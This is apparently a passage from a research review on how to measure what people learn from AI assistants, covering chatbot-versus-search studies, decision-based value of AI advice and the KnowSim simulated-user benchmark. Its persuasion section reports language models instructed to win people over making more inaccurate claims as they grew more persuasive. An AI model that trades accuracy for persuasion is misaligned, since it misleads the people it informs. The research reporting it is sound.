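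In some of the experiments, Melumad and Yun gave both groups the same facts, which one group read in a chatbot's summary and the other found through web links. The summary group still gained shallower knowledge. Melumad (2025), in *Learning via ChatGPT leads to shallower knowledge than using Google search*, attributes this to the summary sparing people the work of choosing, comparing and combining information from several web pages. People whose summary came with web links still learned more shallowly, and the summary left them little motivation to look at the original sources.

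This result shows a limitation of every method that scores the text alone. If two people with the same prior knowledge read different versions of an answer containing the same facts, a formula based on those facts gives both versions the same novelty score, even though the readers can learn different amounts. The new information in an answer limits what someone can learn from it, and how they read determines how much of it they learn.

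How far the experiments support this depends on what "shallower" means. Melumad and Yun measured depth using participants' own ratings, text analysis and human judges. infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (2025) reports that 1,501 evaluators, who did not know where the advice came from, found the chatbot users' advice less helpful, less informative and less trustworthy. These judgements are better evidence than self-report, but they concern what people wrote, and people can know more than they write down. PsyPost's *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* notes that participants' pay didn't depend on the quality of their advice. If reading a summary makes people less willing to put effort into a task, they could write thinner advice even if they had learned just as much.

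A quiz on the shared facts would help separate these explanations. If both groups recalled the facts equally well, the difference would come from how people connect or express them.

### Feeling informed and being informed

Asking people how much they learned is much easier than testing them. The table compares what people said they learned with how they did on tests. Results for the chatbot group come first unless otherwise noted.

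| Study | Learning in tests or written work | What people reported |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, chat added to search | Normalised gain 0.47, search only 0.26 | No significant difference in felt knowledge increase |
| Yu and Karatoprak Ersen | 2.77 unlisted arguments, search 2.58 | Felt learning 3.85 out of 5, search 3.88 |
| Mittal and colleagues | 11.62 points out of 17, search 12.86 | Satisfied in 88% of diary entries, search 89% |
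| Melumad and Yun | Less informative advice | Shallower knowledge |

Self-reports barely differed between the chatbot and search in the first three studies, whether the measured difference favoured the chatbot, favoured search or was close to zero. In the nutrition experiment, people were about equally satisfied with ChatGPT and Google, even though the ChatGPT group had not got better at reading a label. Many product surveys record satisfaction, which isn't the same as feeling that one has learned something. Only Melumad and Yun found that people noticed the difference.

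Self-reports can also reflect what people think of the tool. *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (2025) describes a chatbot that helps German voters compare parties. Its users gave a median rating of 5 out of 7 to the statement that they had gained a better understanding of the political landscape. People with a positive attitude towards AI reported larger gains. They may have used the chatbot better or given it more credit, but we can't tell which without a test.

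Self-reports and test scores sometimes move in opposite directions. *More polished, not necessarily more learned* describes an experiment in which undergraduates who used ChatGPT reported more mental engagement with their work but did worse on a test than students who used traditional methods. *Learning Through Dialogue* (2026) separately measures changes in knowledge and confidence among people in the United States and India who discussed politics with a chatbot. Participants answered knowledge questions and rated their confidence before and after the chat. A person whose confidence rises while their score stays the same may feel informed without having learned anything the test covers.

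### Persuasion without accuracy

A chatbot can also change people's minds without making them better informed. In the UK trials, people agreed more with progressive views on the topics they had researched, such as making net zero a priority. This effect was about as large in the statistical model as the gain in discernment (0.23 compared with 0.26). Opinions like these can't be marked right or wrong, so the shift is a belief update but not an accuracy gain.

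*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports three experiments in which 76,977 UK adults talked to one of 19 language models about political issues. The researchers told the model to win the person over to a particular position. Participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared their final ratings with those of people who had not had a persuasive conversation.

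A version of GPT-4o with web search rated the accuracy of 466,769 claims made by the models, and its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. 81% of the claims were accurate.

Models changed people's opinions more when told to provide facts and evidence than when told to use stories or moral appeals. The instruction to provide facts moved opinions by 10.6 points on average, compared with 8.3 for a basic instruction to be persuasive. But it also made some models less accurate. With this instruction, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, and 62% were accurate. With other instructions it made fewer than ten, and 78% were accurate.

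Hackenburg and colleagues found the same trade-off between persuasiveness and accuracy when they changed the model instead of the instructions. They trained a second model to predict which of several possible replies would be most persuasive, and used it to choose open-source models' replies. This made conversations 2.3 points more persuasive and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. The newer of the two GPT-4o versions was 3.5 points more persuasive than the older one, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower.

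Persuasion and accuracy don't always trade off, though. Training open-source models to imitate successful persuasive conversations raised accuracy by 4.9 percentage points and left persuasiveness about the same. False claims don't seem to explain the persuasion, either. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The number of claims mattered more than whether they were true, and models that made more claims tended to get more of them wrong.

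The researchers also estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive model, instructions and training. The figures in the last two rows of the table are approximate because each is the average number of claims multiplied by the share that was accurate or inaccurate.

| | Average condition | Most persuasive combination |
|---|---|---|
| Change in opinion | 9.4 points | 15.9 points |
| Checkable claims per conversation | 5.6 | 22.5 |
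| Share inaccurate | 16% | 30% |
| Accurate claims | about 5 | about 16 |
| Inaccurate claims | about 1 | about 7 |

People in the most persuasive conversations heard roughly three times as many accurate claims and seven times as many inaccurate ones, so they may have learned more true things and more false things. The experiments measured people's opinions but not their knowledge of the facts, so they can't show whether people ended up better or worse informed overall. Researchers could test this by adding true and false statements like those in the UK trials and checking whether people got better or worse at telling them apart as their opinions shifted.

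Asking participants how much they had learned would not have exposed the problem. When Hackenburg and colleagues asked, participants reported learning more in the conditions that were also more persuasive. A month later, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect on opinions remained. This effect would pass a retention test that checks only whether opinions stayed changed, even if some of the claims behind it were false.

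## What an AI's advice adds to a decision-maker's own information

Many people's past decisions show what they know, so researchers can study their knowledge without giving them a test. A radiologist who flags one chest X-ray and clears another is using information from the images or the patients' histories, and comparing those decisions with later test results shows how good that information was. With enough such records, researchers can estimate how much an AI's advice would add to the information the radiologist already uses.

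Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, turn this idea into a measure called agent-complementary information value. They assume that any information people use eventually shows up as variation in their decisions. If a piece of information still helps predict the outcome once those decisions are known, people did not make full use of it.

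### Inferring knowledge from decisions

The measure needs a decision, a payoff that scores each choice against what happened, one or more signals (anything a decision-maker could observe, including an AI's prediction), and a record of people's decisions. Guo and colleagues use the example of carrying an umbrella. A person loses 100 points for getting caught in the rain without one, 50 for carrying one on a dry day, and none in the other two cases. Carrying one is therefore the better choice when the chance of rain is above one in three.

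Let *D* be the recorded decisions and *V* a new signal. *R* is the average payoff of an ideal decision-maker, who knows how often each outcome goes with each combination of decisions and signals and always makes the best choice. Then

added value of *V* = *R*(*D* and *V*) − *R*(*D*)

Suppose we have 100 days of records for someone who looks at the sky before leaving home but never checks a forecast. The new signal is an AI's forecast.

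| Person's decision | AI forecast | Days | Days with rain | Best choice from the decision alone | Best choice with the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carried umbrella | Rain | 30 | 26 | Carry | Carry |
| Carried umbrella | Dry | 10 | 4 | Carry | Carry |
| Left it at home | Rain | 12 | 8 | Leave | Carry |
| Left it at home | Dry | 48 | 2 | Leave | Leave |

The ideal decision-maker who sees only the person's decisions can do no better than copy them. Copying loses 50 points on each of the 10 dry days when the person carried the umbrella and 100 on each of the 10 rainy days when they left it at home, an average loss of 15 points a day. The forecast changes the best choice on the 12 days when the person left the umbrella at home and the AI predicted rain. Carrying it on those days avoids 800 points of losses and adds 200, so the average loss falls to 9 points a day and the forecast adds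 6 points a day.

The forecast would have added nothing if the person had already been following it. A signal unrelated to rain would also add nothing, so a measured value of zero doesn't by itself show that the person already had the signal's information.

*R*(*D*) can be higher than the payoff the person actually got. If it had rained on half of the days when the person left the umbrella at home, the ideal decision-maker would have inferred a 50% chance of rain from that choice and carried the umbrella. This improvement comes from better use of the person's own information, so the measure does not count it as the AI's contribution. For the same reason, the measure treats someone who reliably picks the wrong option as well informed.

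Simple counting works only if the same situation keeps recurring. For richer signals, such as images, Guo and colleagues train one model to predict the outcome from the decisions alone and another to predict it from the decisions and the signal. They then make the best choice according to each model and average the difference in payoff. The estimate is reliable only if the models' probabilities match how often the outcomes occur.

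An instance-level version of the measure gives each possible signal its own value. In the umbrella example, the AI's 42 rain forecasts saved 600 points, or about 14 each. Its dry forecasts were worth nothing because they never changed the best choice. This version still averages over many days, so it can't show whether a rain forecast told the person anything new on a particular day.

### How much information people left unused

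*Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (Guo, Hartline and colleagues, 2024) applies an earlier form of the measure to data from an experiment by Groh and colleagues, in which people gave the probability that a video was a deepfake, saw an AI's prediction, and could then revise their answer. The AI was correct on about 65% of test videos. Groh and colleagues had also labelled seven features of each video by hand, such as blurriness and whether a face flickered. Of the seven, a flickering face would have added the most to people's unaided judgements and the least to the AI's predictions. The AI had made good use of this clue, which people had largely missed, and seeing its prediction made up for only part of what they had missed.

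In the 2025 paper, Guo and colleagues calculated how much of the available information each set of judgements contained. On their scale, 0% means knowing only how common deepfakes are, and 100% means making ideal use of the seven features and everyone's judgements. People scored about 15% by themselves, and the AI scored about 65%. After seeing the AI's prediction, people scored 30%, less than half the AI's own score.

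They also studied radiologists' written reports on chest X-rays, using blood tests for heart problems as the outcome. A rule-based program reduced each report to a list of symptoms marked as present, absent or uncertain. Each of five image-reading models added at least 20% of the total available information to these lists, and the reports added information to every model. But a radiologist who writes a report is not trying to predict a blood test, and the program kept only the symptoms. Some of what the models appear to add may therefore be things the radiologist knew but had no reason to write down, or wrote down in a form the program ignored.

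Neither analysis tested whether people benefit more from an AI that has more to add. To test this, Guo and colleagues asked 421 people to guess the prices of 12 houses each, first alone and then with an AI's estimate. Participants saw six facts about each house, but the researchers had disguised two of them as "Feature X" and "Feature Y" and changed their scales. One model, AI1, used all six facts, and another, AI2, used only the four that people could understand. The researchers added noise to AI1's inputs so that both models had average errors of about 14%. AI1's added value over people's unaided guesses was 4.6 percentage points of error, and AI2's was 2.0.

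Some participants also saw how much each fact had raised or lowered the estimate. For others, the researchers used the instance-level measure to highlight the facts that gave the estimate its added value. The table shows by how many percentage points each kind of help reduced people's average error.

| What people saw | AI1 | AI2 |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate only | 5.96 | 6.33 |
| Estimate and the effect of each fact | 5.88 | 6.22 |
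| The same, with highlights | 6.94 | 5.31 |

Overall, AI1 reduced errors by 6.24 points and AI2 by 5.96, but the difference was not significant (*p* = .555). AI1 helped more than AI2 only when people saw the highlights. Without them, people may have had no way to tell when AI1's advice contained information they lacked. The benefit of the highlights is less certain than its *p*-value of .002 suggests, because the test seems to treat each person's 12 guesses as independent.

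All of these reductions are larger than the added values of 4.6 and 2.0. This is probably because the AI's estimates also corrected errors in how people used the facts they understood, and the measure does not count such gains.

Data from four older tasks are also mixed. People improved most on a task about art, where the AI had the most to add. But they improved more on a task about cities than on one about census data, although the AI had less to add about cities.

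### When a better AI adds nothing

Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, define the same kind of quantity without reference to recorded decisions. Let *H* be everything the person knows that bears on the decision and *A* the AI's signal. The value *v* of any information is the most it can reduce the expected loss. The marginal value of the AI's information is then

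*v*(*A* | *H*) = *v*(*A*, *H*) − *v*(*H*)

Testing an AI by itself measures *v*(*A*), the value of its advice alone, which can rise without any change in *v*(*A* | *H*), the value the advice adds to what the user already knows. Suppose a pharmacist can answer 80 common questions about medicines but none of 20 rare ones, and knows which are which. One AI answers 50 of the common questions and 10 of the rare ones correctly. Its successor answers all 80 common questions and the same 10 rare ones. The score rises from 60 to 90, but both versions add 10 answers to what the pharmacist knows.

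AI may not usually improve in this way. In Amin and colleagues' model of overlapping evidence, a better AI gathers more evidence at random from a fixed pool. The evidence the user already has and the evidence that is new to them then grow in proportion, so someone who uses the advice perfectly always gains from a better AI. The pharmacist gains nothing because the AI improved only on the common questions, and a single overall score would not show that.

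Conversely, an AI can be useless by itself but valuable to someone who has other information. Amin and colleagues describe a disease that affects 0.1% of patients. A doctor and an AI each flag 70% of patients who have it and 1% of those who don't, and their errors are independent. Among a million patients, 1,000 are ill. The AI alone flags 700 of them along with 9,990 healthy people, so a flagged patient has only a 6.5% chance of being ill. The same is true of the doctor's flags. But both flag 490 ill patients and only about 100 healthy ones, so a patient with two flags has an 83.1% chance of being ill.

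If treatment is worthwhile only above a 50% probability, the AI's flag and the doctor's opinion have value only when combined. A reviewer who judged the AI's flag without knowing the doctor's opinion would call it too weak to matter.

Guo and colleagues' 2024 paper gives an extreme case of a signal that is useful only in combination with another. If the right answer depends on whether two coin flips match, a person who sees both flips knows the answer, but seeing only one doesn't help. To handle such cases, the researchers average what a signal adds over every combination of the other signals, although this cannot account for signals that nobody recorded.

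### The same advice under two payoffs

Whether advice is useful also depends on how much each possible outcome of the decision is worth. Suppose a question has two equally likely answers. A person picks the right one 80% of the time and an AI 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. They agree on 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62% of questions. In the table, *p* is the probability that the person's answer is right.

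| Situation | How often | *p* | Best choice | *p*(1 − *p*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the advice | – | 0.800 | The person's answer | 0.1600 |
| The AI agrees | 62% | 0.903 | The person's answer | 0.0874 |
| The AI disagrees | 38% | 0.632 | The person's answer | 0.2327 |

If a person is rewarded only for choosing correctly, they should keep their own answer even when the AI disagrees. They will be right 80% of the time with or without the AI, so the advice adds nothing.

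Now suppose the person has to state a probability and the loss is its squared distance from the truth. Someone who honestly states *p* has an expected loss of *p*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *p*)*p*² = *p*(1 − *p*). Without the AI, this is 0.160. With the AI, it averages 0.62 × 0.0874 + 0.38 × 0.2327 = 0.143, so the same advice now has a value of 0.017.

A third option can have a similar effect. If the person can also pass the question to a colleague for a sure payoff of 0.75, they should do so whenever the AI disagrees with them, because their own answer then has an expected payoff of only 0.632. The advice adds an average of 0.045 per question, even though the person never switches to the AI's answer.

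The value of an AI's advice also depends on how the AI expresses its answer. Suppose it is right 90% of the time on half of the questions and guesses on the rest, so that it is right 70% of the time overall. If it marks the guesses, the person can ignore those and follow its other answers. The person's success rate then rises from 80% to 85%, even when only the right choice is rewarded.

Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026), in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, found a similar effect of the payoff in real data. They reversed the roles and asked what five radiologists could add to an AI that reads chest X-rays, using five medical conditions for a total of 25 radiologist-condition pairs. When missed cases and false alarms were counted as equally bad, readings that improved the AI's probabilities more also tended to be more useful for the decision, with an average rank correlation of 0.48.

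When a false alarm was treated as five times as bad as a missed case, acting was worthwhile only if the probability of disease was above five-sixths. The X-rays and the radiologists' knowledge were the same as before, but the radiologist's reading never changed the estimated best action in 18 of the 25 combinations. Even among the tenth of cases where the AI and the radiologist disagreed most, about 97% of the readings had no value for the decision.

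Researchers who don't know the payoff can repeat the calculation for every threshold, meaning every probability at which someone might switch from one action to the other. For yes-or-no outcomes, an AI that adds at least as much as another at every threshold does so for every possible payoff. Guo and colleagues found that one of their five X-ray models met this standard against the other four. Often each of two signals adds more at some thresholds, and their ranking then depends on the decision-maker's payoff.

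### Ideal and actual users of advice

All of these values are calculated for a person who uses the advice perfectly. The results on deepfakes and house prices suggest that real people can use it much less well. Amin and colleagues show that, for squared error and some related losses, the actual gain equals the marginal value of the AI's information minus a penalty for misusing it.

In the 80/70 example, suppose the person drops their own view and reports the AI's answer with 70% confidence. Their expected loss is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.210, compared with 0.160 without the AI. Combining the advice with their own view could have reduced the loss by 0.017, but dropping their own view increased it by 0.050, so their loss is 0.067 higher than it could have been.

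Amin and colleagues examine a subtler mistake called correlation neglect, in which people treat the AI's advice as independent evidence even though it draws partly on facts they have already considered. A doctor who has noticed a shadow on an X-ray may become more confident when an AI mentions the same shadow. In their model, advice always helps such a person if less than half of the AI's evidence is familiar. If more than half is familiar, a weak AI does harm because the person counts the familiar evidence twice. For example, if two-thirds of the AI's evidence is familiar, and the person's own evidence is as strong as what everyone knew at the start, the AI helps only if its evidence is more than two-thirds as strong as the person's.

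People could avoid some of these errors if they knew how their mistakes relate to the AI's. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, show that when the two sets of errors are negatively correlated, some ways of combining the two judgements guarantee an improvement on average. These work even when the person is unsure how good the AI's information is.

Advice can also change what people later find out. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) models people who can gather more information, at a cost, after receiving an AI's advice. A doctor who reads a reassuring report might skip a test that would have revealed a problem. Subtracting the doctor's initial information from the doctor's and the AI's combined information would miss this effect, because it treats the doctor's own information as fixed.

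### What decisions do not reveal

Inferring what people know from their decisions requires records of many similar decisions and their outcomes. Hospitals and banks have such records, but a chat user who asks once whether to sign a lease does not, and may never find out whether signing was a mistake. Researchers could pool decisions from many users, but the result would describe the group rather than any one user. If bad sleepers and teenagers chose between the same two bedtime routines, the pooled records would give one value for the advice, even though some already knew it and others did not.

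A recorded choice can also leave out much of what a person knew. Suppose someone is certain of the right answer on half of the questions and has a 60% chance of being right on the rest. Their choices show only that they are right 80% of the time. If an AI only marked the questions on which this person was certain, it would appear to reduce the expected squared error from 0.16 to 0.12, although it had told them nothing new. Recording probabilities instead of choices, as Groh and colleagues did, avoids this error but takes more effort from participants.

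The measure is least suited to requests such as "explain this to me", which often involve no choice and so have no payoff and no outcome to observe. Even when there is a decision to make, an ideal decision-maker has little use for explanations. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, prove that an explanation computed only from the facts of a case and the AI's prediction adds nothing for someone who already has both and uses them perfectly, because that person could work out the explanation themselves.

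Explanations of an AI's advice sometimes help people. In a study of fake hotel reviews that Guo, Ustun and Hullman reanalysed, highlighting the words that mattered to the AI raised people's accuracy by 10 percentage points, while highlighting random words raised it by 7. Random highlights contain no information about the review, so most of the benefit may have come from something else, such as closer reading. In another study, where people judged whether product reviews were positive, explanations made almost no difference. Measuring an explanation's effect on people requires comparing those who see it with those who don't.

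### Turning a free-text answer into a signal

When an answer informs a specific decision, researchers can reduce the text to a few features and treat those as the signal. In *ComplLLM*, Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to extract yes-or-no findings from a text, such as whether a radiology report mentions fluid around the lungs. The training rewards findings that make a better decision possible than an existing recommendation alone allows, so a finding that only repeats the recommendation earns no reward. Adding the selected findings to an image model's predictions of heart problems raised the best attainable accuracy from 81.9% to 83.9%.

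Whether information helps a decision-maker can depend on the form it takes. In one experiment, 232 people judged whether replies in chatbot conversations were toxic. Everyone saw the conversation and a recommendation based on the ratings of one demographic group, and the right answer was the majority view of all raters. People who also saw findings selected to complement the recommendation were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 49.8% without them. People shown another model's direct prediction were right 48.2% of the time, even though that prediction contained more information in theory.

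The recommendation alone was right 84.7% of the time in the test data. If the conversations in the experiment were typical, people would have done much better by copying it. The extracted findings helped, but people still made poor use of the information they had.

Converting texts into findings can lose information. A language model lists the findings and marks which texts contain them, so its mistakes affect the measured value. The procedure also drops rare findings because there are too few examples to estimate their effect. It could therefore drop a warning about taking one medicine with grapefruit juice, even though that might be the most valuable sentence in the answer.

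Another approach leaves the text unchanged and records what people do after reading it. Huang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Decision-Oriented Text Evaluation*, had three experienced investors trade on the basis of daily market reports, some written by journalists and some by GPT-4o. The investors were right on 34% to 40% of their trades after reading the journalists' morning reports and 40% to 49% after reading the GPT-4o versions. With only three people, these differences are weak evidence about readers in general. The study also didn't record any trades made before the investors read each report, so it can compare the reports but can't show what any of them added to what the investors already knew.

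More analysis doesn't necessarily lead to better decisions. *From Text to Trust* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised experiment in which a language model's written analysis of each feature of a task did not significantly improve people's decisions. However, people were better at judging when to rely on the AI if a system chose which analysis to show them based on each analysis's likely effect on their decision.

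Researchers could combine these methods for a narrow question, such as whether a patient can safely drink grapefruit juice with a given medicine. Before reading an answer, each person would make a choice and state a probability. Someone who had not seen those responses would then code the answer for which option it supports, how much confidence it expresses and what reasons it gives. With many people and medicines, and a pharmacist's verdict on each medicine, researchers could calculate how much the coded answer could improve on what people already believed. They could then ask people to choose again after reading, to see how much of that improvement they achieved. This measure would credit an explanation of how grapefruit affects the liver only if it helped someone choose correctly, even if that was what the reader most wanted to understand.

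## Simulated users whose knowledge changes during a conversation

To measure what someone learns by asking an assistant how grapefruit affects the liver, researchers have to know what that person understood before each reply. A quiz after every message would disrupt the conversation and could itself teach the person something. Researchers can avoid both problems by using a simulated user. They write down what it knows at the start, let it talk to an assistant, and update the record after each reply.

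Many simulated users are just language models told to act like beginners, and they tend to know too much, like the stand-ins for common knowledge described earlier. *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (2026) lists "superhuman" knowledge among their faults and argues for explicit limits on what they know. *KNOWSIM* (Lee, Jin and colleagues, 2026) sets such limits and also lets the simulated user learn.

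### From a reference answer to a record of knowledge

KnowSim starts with a question and a reference answer, such as a worked solution or an encyclopedia entry. A language model divides the knowledge needed to understand the answer into 10 to 30 information units, each of which takes two to four sentences to explain. It also marks prerequisites, which are units that someone has to understand before others. One question is how to tell that a slow-growing lymphoma has turned into an aggressive one. Its units include what the slow-growing disease is and the fact that only a biopsy can confirm the change.

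For each unit, the simulated user is in one of four states. The table shows the score for each state and the share of units that start in it.

| State | Score | Novice | Intermediate | Advanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaware | 0 | 50% | 10% | 0% |
| Struggling | 1 | 30% | 20% | 10% |
| Partial understanding | 2 | 10% | 15% | 10% |
| Knows well | 3 | 10% | 55% | 80% |

In each turn, a second language model writes the user's message. It must not mention units the user is unaware of, and it makes realistic mistakes about units the user is struggling with. After the assistant replies, the model labels each unit as well explained, shallow or not mentioned. A definition alone counts as shallow because a good explanation must add something, such as a reason or a worked example.

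Fixed rules then update the record. A good explanation raises the user's knowledge of a unit by one step, while a shallow mention only moves it from unaware to struggling. Users can know a unit well only if they already know all its prerequisites well. If they are still struggling with any prerequisite, their knowledge of the unit can't rise above struggling.

There is also a limit on how much a user can take in at once. Every unit that comes up in a turn adds to the load: 1.75 if the user is unaware of it, 1 if they are struggling, 0.7 if they partly understand it and 0.35 if they know it well. The user's own attempts at reasoning add more. The capacity τ is 0.55 times the number of units, rounded, with a minimum of 2. If the load *L* exceeds it, each step shrinks to this fraction of its normal size:

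1 / (1 + ((*L* − τ)/τ)²)

Partial steps carry over to later turns, and the user never forgets anything. The conversation ends when the user knows 80% of the units well, when progress has stalled for five turns, or after 15 turns.

### Scoring a conversation

Knowledge gain is the total number of steps the user has moved up:

knowledge gain = Σ max(0, final score − starting score)

Delivery calibration measures how well the assistant chose what to explain. Precision is the share of explained units that advanced, and recall is the share of teachable units that advanced. A unit is teachable if the user doesn't yet know it well and has the prerequisites to reach at least partial understanding.

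delivery calibration = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose there are five units, and the last three depend only on the first two. They start at 3, 3, 2, 1 and 0 and end at 3, 3, 3, 2 and 1, so the knowledge gain is 3. If the assistant explained all five and only the three that advanced were teachable, precision is 3/5 = 0.6, recall is 1, and delivery calibration is 1.2/1.6 = 0.75.

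This calculation ignores overload. If all five units were in one reply, the load would be 0.35 + 0.35 + 0.7 + 1 + 1.75 = 4.15, but the capacity for five units is only 3. Each step would shrink to 0.87 of its size, so no unit would move up until a later reply completed the step. If a reply explained only the third and fourth units, the load would be 1.7 and both would move up. The gain would be 2, and with a precision of 1 and a recall of 2/3, delivery calibration would be 0.8. Under these rules, even familiar units use up some of the user's capacity, so restating them leaves less for new ones.

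Knowledge gain counts every step equally, including the step from unaware to struggling, which requires only a mention. With 20 units, a novice starts unaware of ten. An assistant that named all ten over a few short replies without explaining any would earn 10 of the 44 available points. A false explanation counts as shallow, so it can earn a point too. It can't lower the score, because the record has no state for believing something false. KnowSim therefore can't detect the kind of harm in the earlier A-or-B example, where a false answer left the user confident in the wrong option.

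### Comparison with 705 real conversations

To check KnowSim against people, Lee and colleagues collected KnowChat, a set of 705 conversations between online participants and AI assistants. Participants worked on competition mathematics problems in 372 conversations and asked about professional fields such as education or psychology in the other 333. The researchers used a ten-question test to sort participants into novice, intermediate and advanced users.

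Each participant had three conversations. Some participants compared three teaching strategies: adapting to the user's level, explaining everything thoroughly, and asking Socratic questions. Others compared three models. After each conversation, participants rated its overall quality, how well the explanations fitted their level, and whether they had received too much information at once. The mathematics participants also took a knowledge test before and after each conversation.

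The researchers ran KnowSim under the same conditions and checked whether its results matched people's on which of two strategies or models did better on each measure. They left out comparisons in which people's results barely differed between the two. The results matched in 27 of 37 comparisons for mathematics and 26 of 35 for professional questions, when chance would give about half.

Agreement was highest for novices, at 13 of 13 comparisons in mathematics and 10 of 12 for professional questions. For intermediate mathematics users it was only 50%, which is chance level. Lee and colleagues suggest that novices judge a conversation mainly by whether they understand and make progress, while more knowledgeable users also care about things KnowSim doesn't track.

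The significance tests (*p* = .003 for each subject) treat the comparisons as independent, but the same people supplied all the ratings, and if strategy A beats B and B beats C, then A must also beat C. The *p*-values therefore make the evidence look stronger than it is.

Most of the comparisons also concern ratings, and only the mathematics tests can show whether simulated knowledge gain matches real learning. The evidence from those tests is encouraging but far from conclusive. KnowSim's results matched 75% of the comparisons, and its gains had a rank correlation of 0.45 with people's gains across 18 combinations of level and condition (*p* = .061).

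It is also unclear how much updating the record of the user's knowledge helps. Lee and colleagues compared KnowSim with simpler simulated users. One of these, based on *SimulatorArena* by Dou, Galley and colleagues, starts with a description of its knowledge but never updates it. On overall quality, the only measure that all the simulators produce, KnowSim agreed with people in 17 of 22 comparisons (77%), and the one that never updates agreed in 16 (73%).

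Simulated users also engaged with more of the units than real users did in a matched set of mathematics conversations (71% to 78%, compared with 48% to 56%). People skip ideas they find irrelevant, even when they are ready to learn them, so KnowSim probably overstates how much of a reference answer someone would take in.

### Nine assistants and three kinds of user

Lee and colleagues then used KnowSim to compare nine assistants, with their reasoning modes switched off, on 30 mathematics problems and 30 professional questions. The table shows five of the assistants. Overload is the average share of the user's capacity in use, with a maximum of 1.

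| Assistant | Gain, novice | Overload, novice | Gain, intermediate | Gain, advanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 | 15.5 | 0.945 | 5.7 | 0.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 14.9 | 0.940 | 5.6 | 0.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14.3 | 0.882 | 5.6 | 0.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.2 | 0.875 | 5.4 | 0.7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 11.8 | 0.927 | 5.4 | 0.3 |

DeepSeek V4 taught novices the most but nearly filled their capacity. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which came sixth for novices, taught advanced users the most. Lee and colleagues conclude that no single model is best for everyone. The figures for novices are better evidence of differences between models, because advanced users gained less than one step per conversation from any assistant. Among advanced users, Gemini 3.1 Pro led DeepSeek V4 by 0.2 steps per conversation, or about 12 steps across 60 conversations.

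The rule for ending conversations may explain part of the small gains. A conversation ends once the user knows 80% of the units well, and an advanced user starts at about that level. With 20 units, an advanced user starts with 16, which already meets the threshold. With 14 units, they start with 11 and meet it after learning one more.

Delivery calibration was low for every assistant and user level, between 0.07 and 0.13. To find out why, Lee and colleagues classified 214,642 explanations of single units. For advanced users, 89% were redundant because the user already knew the unit well, and only 3% moved the user up a step. For intermediate users, 68% were redundant. For novices, 65% were wasted, 37% because the user lacked a prerequisite and 28% because the reply overloaded them. Another 11% moved the novice up a step.

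### How much redundancy the design builds in

Advanced users know 80% of the units from the start, so an assistant that picked units at random would be redundant about 80% of the time. The observed rate was 89%. Intermediate users know 55% from the start, and the observed rate for them was 68%. The assistants were therefore slightly worse than random choice at avoiding what users already knew, but most of the 89% reflects how much the researchers decided that an advanced user knows.

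The count also includes repetition within a conversation. Nine assistants, 60 questions and three levels make 1,620 conversations, with about 132 explanations in each. No question should have many more than 30 units, so the assistants must have explained the same units repeatedly. Once a user knows a unit well, every further explanation of it counts as redundant, even if the assistant needs it to introduce something new.

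A larger problem is that KnowSim measures only what is in the reference answer. Suppose a doctor who knows the standard signs of an aggressive lymphoma asks about them, and the assistant also describes a recent trial that the doctor hasn't heard of. If the reference answer doesn't mention the trial, there is no unit for it, so it adds nothing to knowledge gain, while the familiar signs still count as redundant. The 89% therefore covers only explanations of reference material, and an expert could already know a much smaller share of the whole reply. This matters most for advanced users, because they are the most likely to need more than a standard answer.

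The result for novices also depends on the researchers' assumptions about capacity and the load for each unit. A higher capacity would have meant less overload. Simulated novices used 88% to 95% of their capacity on average, while novices in KnowChat gave average overload ratings between 2.7 and 3.9 on a ten-point scale on which 3 and 4 mean "slight". Feeling overwhelmed is different from having a high calculated load, but the contrast suggests that the simulated novices may become overloaded too easily.

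The results would be easier to interpret if researchers reported redundancy next to the share of units the user knew at that point in the conversation. They could also add specialist material to the reference answer so that an advanced user still has something to learn.

### Ratings and measured learning

In KnowChat's mathematics conversations, which have both ratings and test scores, people who gave higher ratings tended to have learned less. Across 123 participants, the rank correlation between rated quality and normalised gain was −0.27 (*p* = .003).

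The table shows how three ratings correlated with measured gain. An asterisk marks a *p*-value below .05.

| Level | Participants | Overall quality | Fit to own level | Overload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 41 | −0.21 | −0.32* | 0.26 |
| Intermediate | 35 | −0.36* | −0.25 | −0.15 |
| Advanced | 47 | −0.06 | 0.19 | −0.30* |
| All | 123 | −0.27* | −0.19* | −0.05 |

Part of the overall correlation comes from differences between levels. Advanced users gave the highest quality ratings, but many had little room to improve on the test. Lee and colleagues point out that the correlation was also negative among novices and intermediates, so this ceiling effect can't fully explain it.

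Combining two studies may account for some of the rest. On average, novices who compared teaching strategies gained 0.12 and rated quality 4.15 out of 10, while those who compared models gained 0.02 and rated it 5.83. Pooling the two groups would produce a negative correlation even if ratings and learning were unrelated within each. This doesn't explain the result for intermediates, because those who compared models both learned more and gave higher ratings.

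The correlations compare different people, so they don't show which conversation a given person would prefer. Someone who already understood most of a problem might solve it quickly, enjoy the conversation and have little left to learn. Each participant had three conversations, so comparing each person's ratings and gains across them would better test whether people rate conversations higher when they learn more.

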